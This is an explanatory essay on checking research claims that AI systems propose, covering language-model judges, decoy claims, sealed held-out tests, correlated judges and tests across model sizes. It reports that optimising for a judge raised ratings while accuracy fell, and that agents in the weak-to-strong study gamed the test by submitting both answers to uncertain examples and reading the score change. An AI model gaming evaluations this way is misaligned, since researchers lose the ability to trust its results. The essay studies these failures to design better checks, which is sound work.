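Claims can get higher ratings from a language-model judge while becoming less accurate, which can go unnoticed if nobody checks them against results. Yang and Shi had models propose claims about how the settings of small neural networks interact, such as that one change helps more when another setting is low. They could check each claim exactly because the results for every combination of settings were already in a table. When they optimised a system for the judge's ratings, the ratings rose for all three models that wrote the claims, but the precision of the claims fell by 46% to 68%.

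The same study had a more encouraging result when Claude Sonnet wrote 30 claims and then chose ten in a separate step. Precision rose slightly, from 79% to 83%, and more of its claims were true than a panel of other models had expected. Models can therefore do some useful sorting, but it took a table of correct answers to tell when sorting worked and when it only raised ratings.

Links between fields have no such table, so someone has to make the decoys. Random pairs are the easiest to produce, but most are so silly that even a poor judge can reject them. Some may also be true. In Yang and Shi's tables, 11% to 14% of all possible claims were true.

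Altered links are harder to reject. Someone could take a plausible link and reverse the direction of one finding, or replace one source with a similar paper that doesn't support the step. Shah and colleagues built their test this way. They paired each answer that cited a replaced standard with the same answer dated earlier, when the standard was still in force. In a pilot, this pairing showed that one model objected to nearly every old document, whatever the answer's date. They also counted an error as caught only if the judge gave the right reason, which would be a good rule for decoys too.

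Links that researchers have already refuted make the most realistic decoys, but a language model may have read the refutation. There may also be fewer newly refuted links to choose from. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analysed 39 million papers and found that claims of no effect became much rarer after the release of ChatGPT.

The decoys must also look like the real proposals, so the same model should write both. There must be enough decoys to estimate the judge's false-positive rate. If a judge accepts 50 of 100 decoys, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 40% to 60%. If it accepts none of 60, the rate is probably below 5%.

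Decoys can show that a judge is bad, but when true links are rare, they can't show how many of the other links are true. In the worked example, the judge accepted 510 of 1,000 links. If it accepts every true link and exactly 50% of the false ones, 20 of the links are true. If it instead accepts 51% of the false ones, none are true, and if it accepts 49%, about 39 are. Measuring the false-link acceptance rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 10,000 decoys.

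### A cheap test first

Many links depend on a premise that is quick to check. For instance, if models can't tell announced tests from unannounced ones, there is no point in training on the difference. In preliminary runs for the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that agents did better without a fixed workflow, partly because they then tested an idea's premise with small experiments before full training. A similar check might also have made the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 unnecessary, where the method needed the model to lean clearly towards one answer.

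Suppose a quick test in the worked example passes 90% of the true links and 20% of the false ones. Of the 510 links the judge accepted, 116 would go on to the full experiment, which would confirm about 14 true links and five false ones. Precision would rise from 40% to about 75%, with less than a quarter as many full experiments. The process would miss one or two more true links. This works only if the quick test and the full experiment go wrong for different reasons.

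Agents don't always use the results of their tests, and shuffling the results is one way to check whether they do. Yang and Shi let GPT read the results of 100 quick experiments before making its claims. In one control, GPT received the same experiments with the results shuffled, and in another it received no results. It did better with the real results on both sets of tables, so it was using them. But on one set, just asking for 40 claims worked as well and cost less. On the other, precision fell from 69% to 50% because GPT made more surprising claims.

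Computing costs need not be a barrier for small models. Each short training run in the August study needed only one processor. Chen and colleagues estimated that running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the processor, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers.

### Sealed tests

An agent that sees its score after every attempt will eventually fit the test. In the weak-to-strong study, the agents picked out the five test examples they were least sure of, submitted both possible answers for each, and worked out the correct one from the change in the score. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only if the limit was as strict as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

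Wen and colleagues had also set aside test questions that were harder or came from a different source, but these didn't expose every shortcut. In mathematics, agents found that the most frequent answer to a question was often correct, and methods based on such patterns also scored well on the set-aside questions. The researchers therefore recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets.

For the August study, Chen and colleagues stored the held-out data under a separate user account, where the agents' account could not read it. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and received only overall scores on the other benchmarks. The researchers told the agents that there would be a held-out benchmark, but not which one.

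A held-out test is no longer an independent check once someone has used it to choose between options. When Chen and colleagues had several leading methods, they took the one with the best held-out score into the final round. Because that benchmark had then become part of the selection, they relied on automatic audits with Petri as the real test, since they had not used those audits to select anything in those runs. Checking a link between fields likewise requires at least two reserved sets of data, one for choosing between versions of the link and one for testing the chosen version.

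The choice of held-out data also limits the conclusion. Chen and colleagues' held-out benchmarks tested the same mechanism in a new setting. A method that stops a model from lying under pressure might not stop it from lying on instruction, and their test would not show that.

### Repeats that differ

The last two rows of the worked example differ only in whether the repeat shares a flaw with the original. Running the same code with a new random seed can expose a lucky result but not a bad benchmark. A better repeat changes whichever assumption seems most doubtful, for example by using new data, a different measure, or code written independently by another group. Similarly, *Centralized scientific communities* found that published claims are less likely to agree with later large-scale experiments when they come from tightly connected communities, where the same people and methods recur.

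Asking several language models for their opinion gives less independence than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two chatbot replies and measured how far their errors coincided. They converted the result into an effective number of judges:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges made from five small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so they gave about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so using these three models from different companies gave only about as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

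Mixing six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the small models added more errors of their own. An independent judge is worth adding only if it is also reasonably accurate. Hossain and colleagues suggest measuring independence and accuracy on a small set of examples with trusted answers before relying on a vote. That set could include the decoys and some links known to be true.

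### Larger models

A link that holds in a small model may fail in the models that people use. In the August study, the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, which is good evidence that they can survive a modest increase in size. But Chen and colleagues started with models of only two to seven billion parameters, and the weak-to-strong method produced no clear gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

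A test on a small model can also miss a link that would hold in a larger one. Wen and colleagues report that methods based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. A failure in a small model therefore doesn't rule out a link that depends on such methods. Testing at several sizes would take more work, but it would show whether the effect grows or shrinks with model size, which is more useful for predicting what a production model will do.

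### When no experiment can decide

Some links are conceptual. An experiment can measure whether unannounced tests change a model's behaviour, but not whether deterring a factory owner is the right way to think about aligning an AI system. Researchers can still read the sources, search for earlier versions and include decoys, but then they have to judge the arguments.

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) observe in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the conclusion. They collected 951 critiques of positions in AI safety, decision theory, ethics and other subjects. Experts rated how central each critique was to the position and how strong, correct and clear it was. One critique of the inspection link might be that a factory owner remembers the last inspection and fears the next, whereas a model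 may have no memory of earlier conversations. Experts could rate that objection without first deciding whether the analogy is right.

These ratings are slow to make and partly subjective. A short critique takes 5 to 15 minutes to rate, so the 1,458 ratings in the dataset would have taken at least 120 hours, and one person made about two thirds of them. We can't yet rely on language models to do this instead. In one example, an argument tries to derive a moral conclusion from two facts, that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this critique almost no credit, since the premise only reports a belief, but Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9 out of 1. More capable models generally scored better, but letting them reason for longer usually didn't help. Cooper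 and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by recognising the style of good critiques, because the experts wrote many of the good ones.

To test a method of checking proposed links, researchers need questions with known answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* suggests using problems that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't, and links between fields are problems of this kind. An economist could plant mistakes in the economic half of several links, much as Carlsmith proposed for philosophical arguments, and alignment researchers could then try to find them with and without help from an AI system. Nobody has reported such a trial on links between fields. It also wouldn't show whether the method works on questions where the experts themselves are wrong.

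Finished research is another source of known answers. In a test that also remains a proposal, a team of people and agents would receive the notes from a completed project and try to reach its conclusions. This would test judgement over a whole piece of research instead of a single argument. The project must be too recent for the model to have learned about it in training, so the supply of suitable projects shrinks with each new model. Liu and colleagues note that they would have to rebuild their own test for any model with a later training cut-off. If a project's published conclusion is wrong, the proposed test would reward agreement with the mistake.

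Debate could help a judge find the weak step in a long argument, and researchers have tried it on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues see two remaining problems with using it to check conceptual links. First, the disputed step may be a matter of judgement on which experts could disagree, such as whether a model's lack of memory ruins the analogy with a factory owner. Second, existing forms of debate treat a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas the case for most links combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may share an assumption. No one has tested whether debate can make such questions easier to judge.

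They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would extend the use of decoys from single links to whole bodies of research. It would show which kinds of planted error people miss, but not how often agents make those errors unprompted.
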